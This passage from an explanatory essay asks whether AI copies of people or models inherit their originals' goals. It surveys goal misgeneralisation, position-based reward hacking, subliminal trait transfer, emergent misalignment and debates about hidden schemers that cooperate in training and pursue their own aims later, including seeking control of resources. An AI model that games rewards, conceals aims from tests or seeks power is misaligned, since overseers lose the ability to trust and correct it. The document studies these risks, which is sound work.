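Sometimes a wrong goal shows only when a system runs for longer than it did in training. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. One agent was trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around and shields were nearly always useful. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on games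 of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but they give little evidence of how often. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The agent that followed the bad guide, however, was an existing system built for another purpose. Their definition also requires only that the behaviour be consistent with some unintended goal, not that the system represent that goal internally.

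### Language models that learn the wrong rule

Language models can pick up a wrong rule from examples alone. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large model from 2021, ten sample dialogues in which its role was to ask for the unknown values in an expression such as $x + y - 3$ and then evaluate it. Every sample contained exactly two unknowns. With one or three unknowns, Gopher generally produced the right questions. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" The samples were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first", but Gopher's behaviour matched only the second rule.

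*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment closer to CoinRun, in which language models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was correct for every training question, but the models learned to choose answers by position instead of content, and their behaviour also changed on data unlike the training questions.

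The same paper describes a 2023 experiment that produced a similar bias without any training. The experimenters showed models examples in which the answer was always A, and the models then wrote arguments for A without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent. A charity that asked its copy to explain each approval could have the same problem, because a copy that based its approvals on the signature might still give a sensible explanation about the budget.

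### How often students agree with their teachers

Distillation lets researchers measure behavioural match directly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measured how often a student model picks the same category as its teacher for images that neither has seen. In several of their experiments, the student had the same design as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible.

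With handwritten digits and plenty of training images, the student agreed with its teacher more than 99 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement between single networks of the same design stayed below 80 per cent, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images. With a teacher made up of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86 per cent agreement.

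Those figures overstate how much the student learned from its particular teacher. Two good models will often agree because both are right. If one gets 95 per cent of images right and the other 75 per cent, they must agree on at least 70 per cent, even if they are unrelated. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained other students in the same way from different teachers. In many cases, these students agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as its own student did.

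The low agreement had two possible causes. The student might not have seen enough of the teacher's answers to tell the teacher's policy from similar ones, or it might have failed to match even the answers it had seen. Extra images helped only a little with the first problem and made the second worse. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, student and teacher agreed on only 79 per cent of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000 passes, which is far more than is usual.

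A perfect solution existed, namely the teacher's own weights, but training didn't find it. To see how much of a head start the student needed, Stanton and colleagues mixed the teacher's finished weights $\theta_t$ with random ones $\theta_r$:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r.$$

The student's final agreement was low when $\lambda$ was 0.25 or below, but nearly 100 per cent when it was 0.375. Starting the student from the same random weights as the teacher made no difference. Agreement on new images was 77.1 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent when the student started from unrelated random weights.

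This matters for guarantees about imitation learning, such as Foster and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the learner finds the candidate policy that best fits the record. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, an exact fit was available to the student models, but training did not find it.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students never agreed with their teachers 100 per cent of the time, across several datasets and amounts of data, although students that agreed more tended to gain more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no reliable relationship between students' agreement with their teachers and their scores on reasoning tasks. On two sets of mathematical word problems, students that agreed more with the teacher did worse, so fidelity can't be inferred from a good task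 score.

Stanton and colleagues' test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the 86 per cent figure is in-distribution. A stricter test would train the student on one kind of material and evaluate it on a completely different kind. Experiments on subliminal learning do this, but they measure a single trait rather than overall agreement.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

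Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* the following year. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat part of it:

1. Give a teacher model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls.
2. Have it continue thousands of number sequences, and throw out anything that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers.
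3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, starting from the same model that the teacher was made from.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that student models trained on numbers from a teacher model often acquired the teacher's preference, and that misaligned behavior could pass from teacher to student in the same way. For comparison, a control student received the same training on numbers from a model without the trait.

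Van der Weijden and colleagues also tested the effect with politicians instead of animals. A control student based on Qwen2.5 named Donald Trump as its favourite in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured Trump named him in about 78 per cent. People inspecting the data would have been unlikely to notice the preference, since a simple classifier did barely better than chance at telling the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from the control's.

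The effect is also inconsistent. Student models whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Ministral showed almost no effect with any trait. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), preferences prompted in teachers transferred to a meaningful degree in only one of four models, and a more complex prompted idea, that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer.

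### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, and offered a mathematical reason why a shared starting point should matter. A simple version goes as follows. The student starts with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has weights $\theta_0 + \Delta_T$, where $\Delta_T$ is the small change that gave it the trait. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

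$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

To this approximation, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves partly towards that change whenever the change affects the numbers at all, even if the numbers have nothing to do with owls. The argument no longer works if the student starts from different weights, because its outputs then respond differently to changes.

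This explains why a shared start can matter here when it made no difference to Stanton and colleagues' student models. Training had moved their teachers far from the random weights they shared with the students. In subliminal learning, the teacher and student both start from the same trained language model, and the teacher differs only slightly from it.

A shared start is not strictly necessary. For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose training histories are public. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how large the rise was in those cases.

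| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control (% of runs) | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37 | 2.5 |
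| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Even the weakest of these results is well above chance, but most of the effect disappears when the finished models differ. In the Pythia runs, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability.

Tang and colleagues also tried a richer form of distillation, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This result is easier to explain, because the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the animal's name even when the name never appeared in the text. When Tang and colleagues hid the probabilities for ten animals' names, most of the transfer disappeared.

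### What the student actually acquires

A trait passed from one model to another may appear only under certain instructions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, using a standard opening instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. With that instruction, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9 per cent of answers about its favourite animal. The figure was 13.0 per cent with no opening instruction, compared with 8.9 per cent before fine-tuning, and 0.9 per cent with an instruction identifying the student as Qwen. A tester who used only the Qwen instruction would have concluded that the trait had not passed to the student.

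Nief and colleagues attribute subliminal learning entirely to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to add to them. The effect vanished when they used full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) broadly agree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, where they found that the effect is typically absent in full fine-tuning and grows stronger when the developer restricts how the model can change. But Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so calling it an artefact of LoRA goes a little too far.

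Papers offer competing explanations of how the numbers carry a preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces it to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect, and adding it to a model with no special instruction produced the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network, which would explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. In some models, though, much of the signal survives without the original order. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often it used each number, and these draws kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models but at most 36 per cent in OLMo.

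A student model can acquire traits by imitation that differ a good deal from its teacher's, so these experiments don't prove that imitation copies hidden goals. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also came to favour traits similar to the teacher's, such as cities in the same region, and these often gained more than the teacher's own trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared teachers that loved a trait, hated it or merely thought about it. All three kinds of teacher shifted how their students represented unrelated images, by about the same amount and always towards the trait. The students' verbal answers did reflect the teacher's attitude. Students of crimson-loving teachers named crimson as their favourite colour 65 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students of crimson-hating teachers. Some of what passes between models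 therefore seems to be an association with a topic, which doesn't determine whether the student will seek or avoid it.

The most relevant result for a copy put to work comes from *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), which tested whether a student model inherits its teacher's bias towards an unsafe action. The researchers had the teacher carry out safe tasks that didn't call for this action, filtered the records for suspicious words, and trained the student on the rest. The student still inherited the bias. Part of the effect came from distillation itself, since it also appeared in a control trained on records of the same format. When the agents could investigate before acting, that part vanished, but the part specific to the teacher's bias remained. If the charity replaced an AI bookkeeper with a cheaper copy, a clean record of routine payments would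 not guarantee that the copy behaved well elsewhere.

### Narrow training that changes conduct elsewhere

Unlike the harmless-looking training data in subliminal learning, the data in emergent misalignment usually contain a recognisable fault, but the effects spread far beyond that fault. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models fine-tuned on insecure computer code became misaligned in general, giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists other training data that have since produced the effect, including harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes and examples of cheating to earn reward.

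Researchers usually test a fine-tuned model for misalignment by asking it open questions and having another model score each reply from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models on narrow material about medicine, finance and sport, then collected eight replies to each of 168 questions outside those subjects. The misalignment rates were 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent.

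Low rates of misalignment are harder to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, reports a control in which the training data expressed only unusual but harmless tastes. Of the coherent replies, 5.9 per cent counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 per cent after training on a taste for toilet humour. Another group had reported 4.0 per cent after training on deliberately bad code. Fine-tuning may therefore produce a rate of a few per cent simply by disturbing the model. The rates of around 30 per cent are much too high to dismiss on those grounds, though they come from different models and questions.

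A leading explanation is that the model already contains a range of characters, learned from the text it was first trained on, and that narrow training strengthens one of them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening individual patterns produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in previously well-behaved models, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rates back to nearly normal.

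The misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning spreads unevenly, however. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions drew much worse answers than others, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which ones. The model's earlier training therefore helps determine where the misalignment appears.

The same mechanism can produce harmless results. Nief and colleagues mention an experiment in which models fine-tuned on bird names from an earlier century sometimes took on the persona of someone from that century. That persona is a reasonable guess about who would write such a list, though nothing in the list requires it.

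A copy of a person might also go beyond its records in this way, for better or worse. If a model has read a great deal about careful treasurers, fine-tuning it on one treasurer's prudent decisions could make it cautious about frauds that her records never mention. That would help the charity, but the caution would be that of a typical careful treasurer. If the real one is unusually strict about consultancies and relaxed about travel expenses, the copy would have no information about that. Now suppose she approved a series of vague invoices after checking each one by telephone, and the calls left no trace in the records. Fine-tuning on those approvals could lead the model to act as a careless character, perhaps in matters well beyond invoices.

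### From copied models to copied people

A person's records can be as ambiguous as a game in which the coin never moves, so a copy of a person could go wrong as the CoinRun agent did. The experiments don't show how likely that is. The CoinRun agent had learned only from rewards in one game, whereas a language model has been trained on text about boards, fraud and forged signatures before it is shown any of the treasurer's payments. This background may make the endorsement rule easier to learn, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. Language models have presumably been trained on plenty of multiple-choice questions too, and those trained on examples where A was always correct still learned to choose answers by position.

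Copying a model by distillation offers better conditions than copying a person. Stanton and colleagues' student models were trained on the teacher's probability for every category, could have been given more of its answers, and often shared its design. A treasurer's copy is trained on 5,000 decisions and works quite differently from her brain. It could still agree with her on more than 86 per cent of routine payments, because choosing between approval and refusal is much easier than choosing among 100 categories. Stanton and colleagues' control applies to the treasurer's case more readily than their percentages do. The charity could build a second copy from another treasurer's records and check how often it agrees with the charity's own treasurer. If the second copy agrees with her nearly as often as her own copy does, most of the agreement reflects what treasurers have in common.

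The fine-tuning results also don't apply directly to copies made by prompting, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. A prompted copy can still pick up the wrong rule from its examples, as Gopher did when it asked unnecessary questions.

The subliminal learning result applies least to copies of people. The treasurer shares no weights with a language model, so the argument about shared starting weights gives no reason to expect her unspoken aims to reach the copy through her invoices. However, developers who have too little material from a person could ask a language model to write more in the same style, then use the result to fine-tune a copy from the same base model as that language model. The copy could then acquire preferences from the model that wrote the extra material, and neither the treasurer nor anyone else reading it would be likely to notice.

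## Whether a good imitator takes on its original's goals

A very good imitator of a decent person might be decent itself, or it might behave decently only because accurate imitation requires it. Trained systems can learn the wrong goal, but that doesn't mean such an imitator would. Most people who have argued about this are worried about AI systems far more capable than any human. The charity has the same question about its treasurer's copy, with less at stake.

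### How fast trust weakens as copies become less exact

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), was working on a plan to build powerful AI out of imitations. Developers would train a system to imitate a trusted person, have many copies of it work together on harder problems, train a new system to imitate the group, and repeat. Eliezer Yudkowsky published his objections, along with Christiano's replies, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*.

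Yudkowsky was excited by the plan's idea that an exact imitation of a person would be as trustworthy as that person. A system trained to win the person's approval, by contrast, might get it in ways the person would hate. Exact imitation also avoids what he calls the X-and-only-X problem. If someone orders a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, it is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. If the programmer were an exact imitation of somebody who would never add a hidden transmitter, nobody would need to check for one.

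Neither man expected developers to achieve exact imitation, so it matters how quickly this guarantee weakens. Yudkowsky thought this depends on how the copy differs from the original, and he considered three cases.

A copy's messages might differ from its original's in only a few characters. Yudkowsky expected the guarantee to disappear very quickly in this case if something clever was choosing the differences. A 200-character payment instruction could be 99 per cent identical to the treasurer's and still send the money to a different account.

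Or the copy might behave exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. If developers knew for certain that this was the only difference, Yudkowsky would consider the guarantee pretty good, since a slightly less intelligent Christiano wouldn't start hiding transmitters in programs. Similarly, a slightly less able treasurer wouldn't start stealing from the charity. The guarantee wouldn't rule out honest mistakes, though. She might pay the £40,000 because she failed to connect the crooked director with the consultancy.

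Finally, a human judge might be unable to tell a copy from a person. Tests like the Personal Imitation Game provide this kind of evidence. Yudkowsky thought that it guarantees nothing, because the copy could still do any harm that the judge can't detect.

A clumsy copy can deserve more trust than one that fools everybody, and an accuracy score doesn't show which one to trust. Suppose two AI copies of a company treasurer each disagree with her on 1 per cent of payments. One makes the sort of slip she makes when she's tired, and the other disagrees only when a director stands to gain. Their accuracy scores are the same, but only the first is safe to employ.

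Even an exact copy can produce bad results if people use it in a strange enough way. Christiano planned to use large groups of copies, each working briefly on a small piece of a problem. Yudkowsky objected that good people who each see only a fragment can jointly carry out a harmful plan that none of them understands. If the charity ran a thousand copies of its treasurer and showed each copy one line of an invoice, they could all miss a fraud. Christiano agreed this could happen but thought developers could combine copies in ways that avoided it.

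### The price of telling good imitators from bad ones

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outdoing them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A system that could imitate a person exactly would therefore be more capable than that person, and developers would have to trust it before they had a trustworthy imitation to help them.

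Christiano had once suggested a way around this, which was to train a great many predictors, compare them, and check with the real person whenever they disagreed. (The imitator that asks for help, described earlier, works on a similar principle.) Yudkowsky tried to estimate the cost. Suppose an unfaithful predictor reserves a total probability of one in a million for harmful messages that the person would never send, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Every genuine message then reduces its odds against a faithful predictor by a factor of only $1 - 10^{-6}$. Getting those odds down to about a thousandth takes seven million messages:

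$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{7{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-7} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}100}.$$

In Christiano's plan, each of these samples would take a person a day of thought. Yudkowsky doubled the figure to 14 million because, among a million predictors, some unfaithful ones would get lucky. Christiano thought a cleverer method might need only a small, fixed number of checks for each bad predictor, but he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors for other reasons.

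His main reply was that he wasn't relying on perfect imitation. He expected the copies to make mistakes constantly, but wanted to make sure none of those mistakes amounted to working towards a harmful end. He proposed "informed oversight", in which a more capable system examines a weaker one's internal workings and identifies harmful side effects of its actions. Developers would also look for situations where the system was likely to behave badly, or try to prove there were none.

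Christiano considered both of these problems hard, and said he would largely give up on his approach if either proved impossible. So even Christiano, who was defending the plan, didn't think a close match in behaviour would be enough. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether anyone could solve the two problems.

### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky has since argued more generally against expecting imitators to share human motives. He does so in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. He imagines an excellent actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a particular bar will say. She doesn't get drunk by doing this, and getting drunk would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol. If someone kept adjusting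 her brain to improve her predictions, much as training adjusts a language model, they would soon undo any adjustment that made her drunk. She could also play one of the drunks on request while staying sober.

People sometimes predict each other by sharing a feeling, as when a friend guesses what Alice will do when she's angry by letting himself feel a little of her anger. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this works because the two of them have the same kind of brain. A language model starts out with nothing like a human brain, so they don't expect it to learn about anger by becoming angry. They think even a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would be acting out that kindness.

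In 2023, Yudkowsky also argued that predicting text can be far harder than writing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. A reader who has seen only the product has to factor it to predict the primes. Similarly, predicting exactly which mistakes people will make requires a great deal of knowledge that they don't need to make them. A predictor can therefore keep improving after it becomes more capable than the people it predicts. Yudkowsky thought it would be surprising if such a system still reasoned as people do.

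The actress illustrates why accurate prediction doesn't require shared motives. But a sober actress who plays the treasurer perfectly will refuse the crooked director's payment, because the treasurer would refuse it. Her own motives matter only if she wants something besides a good performance and has a chance to get it by dropping the role. Nothing in the story of the bar suggests that she does. The danger depends on a separate argument by Yudkowsky and Soares that training leaves AI systems with strange preferences of their own. Unwanted aims could also come from training that goes beyond prediction, since developers now reward models for solving mathematics problems and for giving answers that another model rates highly.

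### Copying how a person reasons

Christiano agreed in 2023 that a language model is a predictor, and that a nearly perfect one would think very differently from a human. But he asked whether a model's useful thinking mostly happens before it predicts what a person would say, or through that prediction. To test this, one could ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, then ask it to predict what a person would write while working through the same question step by step. If the second forecast is better, the model must be getting some of its ability by copying human steps of reasoning. Those steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people to them.

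Christiano thought each method was better in some respects. He expected AI to transform the world well before models came close to perfect prediction, so he considered this an open empirical question for the systems that matter most.

When the charity's treasurer sees an unfamiliar supplier, she may ask who owns it and whether the board has discussed it. A copy that has learned to ask those questions and act on the answers could catch a fraud unlike anything in her records, but a copy that decides just from the look of the invoice probably couldn't. The charity can't tell which kind it has from the copy's written reasoning alone, because language models can give sensible explanations for choices they made on other grounds.

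Christiano also doubted that we can learn much about imperfect predictors from how hard perfect prediction is. In a game of rock, paper, scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance but encrypted, perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. But a player who ignores the encrypted message will still win a third of the time, and doing so takes no mathematical skill.

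Other critics of Yudkowsky's argument point out that a predictor with limited resources has to use them selectively. Predicting a person's random slips would take too much computation. Her habitual errors are more predictable, and the easiest way to predict them is often to follow the same faulty reasoning. So limited resources can make a predictor work more like the person it imitates. But they can also encourage shortcuts, such as checking for a signature instead of working out what a board would endorse, which takes much more computation.

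A related view, which the pseudonymous writer janus made popular, treats a language model as a simulator. A program that simulates physics applies the same rules to whatever objects a user puts in it. In this view, a language model has learned rules for how text continues, and applying them repeatedly produces characters. The characters may have goals even if the model has none. A copy of the treasurer would be one such character, and its choices could keep tending towards what the board would endorse even if the model itself had no goal involving the board.

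The simulator view fits the fact that one model can play both HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. Because the same model can produce many other characters, the view also suggests why copies drift out of character in long conversations and why narrow training can bring out a different character. Under either view, a user should worry about what might change the character. If the model is more like an actress, the user should also worry that something behind the character could choose when to drop it.

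### Conduct that no human has ever shown

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, two of the researchers behind the proofs about cautious imitators, argue that an advanced imitator probably wouldn't cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator should be a good one.

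Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. Several of these suppose that some component of the imitator develops aims of its own. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued that a system able to simulate a person's planning must itself contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan does nothing until somebody carries it out. To predict how someone would get computers manufactured, an imitator might work out which e-mails and payments that person would send. The result is a set of numbers in the computer's memory, and the planning component has no way to send the e-mails.

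Another argument is that a component that decides what the imitator should think about might learn that it could predict better by taking over more computers. Cohen and Hutter answer that, in all the data this component has received, its choices have affected only the calculation it belongs to. It can do its job with a simple model of the world in which its influence ends there, so they see no reason for it to adopt a more complicated one.

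The most troubling possibility is that the imitator contains a component with its own goal, which cooperates during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues that goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter argue that the component's only useful job while cooperating would be to approve the work of whichever part was actually imitating the human, which takes no intelligence. They expect further training to gradually remove the component or put its capacity to better use. They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on how future systems are designed.

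These are good reasons to doubt that a hidden schemer is the usual result of imitation learning. The main argument is weaker for unfamiliar situations, because it relies on the assumption that an advanced imitator will still imitate well when it has a chance to take control of the world. No human has been in that situation, so there can be no training data from it. Training corrects mistakes about what people did, so good behaviour there has to come from generalisation. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues were later more pessimistic, and proved that even an ideal imitator can assign some probability to acts its original would never take.

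Their argument also offers no protection in ordinary cases, because it rules out only conduct wildly unlike any human's. Many human treasurers have paid fraudulent invoices, so a copy that pays the crooked director is still a good imitation of a treasurer, even though the treasurer it was meant to copy would refuse.

### Planning without the original's limits

A copy could also have its original's goal but pursue it too far. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that because human decisions involve planning, a system that imitates them well should learn a planning process close to the human one, but probably not identical to it. The system might miss the limits on how far ahead a person looks or how much they want.

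Suppose a repair to the charity's roof would cost £40,000 and save £5,000 a year. Over $H$ years, its value is

$$5{,}000H - 40{,}000.$$

The treasurer looks five years ahead, sees a loss of £15,000, and refuses. A copy that cares just as much about saving the charity money but looks twenty years ahead sees a gain of £60,000 and approves. Her records are consistent with either time horizon if every payment in them paid for itself within a year.

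With no limit, the difference becomes much more serious. Anything that gave the copy slightly more control over the charity's money every year would eventually outweigh any one-off loss. Krueger fears that such a planner would acquire instrumental goals, which are aims worth adopting because they help with almost anything else. Gaining control of resources is the standard example.

Krueger was quite uncertain about how much this matters. He noted that small errors in the learned process might be harmless, and that developers might be able to choose types of model that can't learn to plan. People may also base their decisions on information that the imitator lacks, so it might learn something that looks very different from their planning.

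Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be clever enough to tell human plans from optimal ones. Someone may agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, but doesn't seize the world's resources to make sure the paper is good. A planner without human limits would therefore predict people badly. It could fit the data only by behaving like a person in most contexts and switching to unlimited planning in a few special ones, which they consider a "curiously cumbersome" explanation. They expect an advanced training method to make any small change to the imitator that would improve its predictions.

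This is a strong reply wherever the limit shows up in the data. A language model's training data describes millions of people who gave up or settled for something adequate, which is ample evidence that human ambition is limited. There is no such evidence for the treasurer's five-year horizon unless her records include longer-term proposals that she turned down. The claim that training will fix the error has the same weakness, because training can correct an error only if it leads to a wrong answer on some training example. The CoinRun agent had no such example in training, so it kept running to the right.

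### Adding data from the brain

Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, accepts the actress argument and looks for a way to do without the actress. He thinks the best example of a more capable system sharing a less capable one's aims would be a fast emulation of someone's brain, which would probably care at least a little about its original. Nobody can scan a brain in enough detail, so he wants to train an imitator until it becomes something like an emulation.

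Wyeth explains the actress's advantage in terms of computation. Training usually scores an imitator on the probabilities it assigns to the original's actions. Suppose the treasurer refuses a certain kind of payment 1 per cent of the time. Each simulation of her produces only one decision, so estimating that 1 per cent to within about a tenth of its value would take roughly 10,000 runs. A system that can work out the probability by analysing her therefore has an advantage over one that simulates her. If her next action were certain, one run would be enough to predict it, and this advantage would disappear.

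Wyeth therefore proposes making her actions easier to predict:

1. Record the person's brain activity and other bodily signals along with her actions.
2. Train a new network to predict the actions from these recordings.
3. As training continues, supply older and older brain data, so that the network can't just read off a decision she has already made.

The third step is difficult because older brain data leave more uncertainty about what the treasurer will do, which could give the advantage back to a cleverer predictor. Wyeth hopes that advances in learning theory will show how to manage the process. He thinks the bigger obstacle is that the recordings must include everything outside the person that affects her decision. If the recordings leave out a phone call that makes the treasurer suspicious, the network has to learn to predict both callers and the treasurer.

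Wyeth also warns developers against starting from a large existing language model. A copy built that way could begin with abilities well beyond the person's, and he thinks it's unlikely to generalise as the person would. He expects prompting to be even worse. This is an opinion, not an experimental result, but it applies to nearly all of today's digital twins.

Wyeth thinks getting an imitator to generalise properly is closer to an ordinary machine-learning problem than to a philosophical puzzle. In the comments on his post, one sceptical reader called performance on unfamiliar data a notorious problem for machine learning and hadn't heard of much progress on it. Wyeth replied that generalisation is improving rapidly in practice and that theorists understand it better than they used to. Both may be right, because a method can get better at new cases on average while its users still can't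 know whether it will get a particular rare case right.

Other readers doubted that a faithful copy would be good enough. They argued that a perfect copy of a ruthless person would be ruthless, and that organisations that built minds unlike ours might outcompete those that relied on copies. Wyeth hoped that other copies would restrain the ruthless ones and that regulation could hold back the competitors. Readers also objected that a copy running much faster than its original would soon have different values. He answered that people usually endorse the ways their values change, but he conceded in his post that a copy made once would tend to drift from its original unless it kept studying that person.

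### Motives that are close enough

A copy's motives may not have to be exactly right. In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will have alien motives, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, but he doesn't share their conclusion that this will make the systems catastrophic. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic and was speaking only for himself.

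Carlsmith imagines two AI systems. One cares about honesty, and the other cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that has led to the same behaviour in every test. They will behave differently in some situations, but perhaps not in any they actually meet. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, probably also disagree about what honesty requires in some bizarre hypothetical case. If we trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, a small difference between her concept of honesty and Bob's isn't a good reason to expect him to lie.

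How much the copy's goal differs from the treasurer's matters less than which decisions the difference changes. The treasurer approves what the board would endorse, while the copy might approve anything the board wouldn't object to after reading the full details. These rules give different answers when the directors are indifferent, but both reject the crooked director's payment. The signature rule also agrees with the treasurer on every recorded decision, but it approves the payment.

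Carlsmith thinks small differences are especially dangerous when a system tries to maximise something over the long term. Recognising an unusual photograph of a cat is easier than producing the most cat-like image possible, because searching for an extreme leads to the cases where a slightly wrong concept fails. He accepts that a slightly wrong goal, pursued hard enough, could lead to a nearly worthless world. But a system can use a rule against lying as a filter, rejecting any action that would be a lie and then choosing among the rest on other grounds. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a comparable argument that a slightly wrong filter would lead to disaster.

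He also points out that machine-learning systems often do well on new kinds of input, even though many other rules would fit their training data. Image classifiers can be reliable in practice despite making some mistakes that no human would. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives, although a system can understand honesty without caring about it.

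Carlsmith accepts that the comparison with image classifiers has a limit. A capable AI system might behave well in tests so that it can misbehave later, which nobody suspects classifiers of doing. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives, and hopes that less capable systems can help researchers find an alternative.

His standard also differs from persona fidelity. He wants AI systems to follow instructions without seizing power, and a system could do that while being a poor copy of anyone. A copy of the treasurer that refused every payment to a new supplier would never pay the crooked director's consultancy, but it would also turn away honest builders she would have hired.

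### Where they part

Everyone in this debate could accept that a copy may match its original on familiar tasks without sharing her motives. They disagree about what imperfect training is likely to produce. Christiano expected models to get at least some of their ability by reproducing human reasoning, while Yudkowsky expects a capable predictor to work in ways mostly foreign to us. Whether a model reproduces human reasoning can be tested one task at a time, and the answer may well differ between tasks.

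It is harder to find out whether a predictor has aims beyond predicting. Cohen and Hutter think training on human behaviour would tend to remove such aims, while Yudkowsky and Soares think training tends to create them. A system that had such aims but was cooperating for now would pass the same behavioural tests as a system without them, so more of these tests can't settle the question. Researchers would have to understand what happens inside the system, as Christiano hoped they would.

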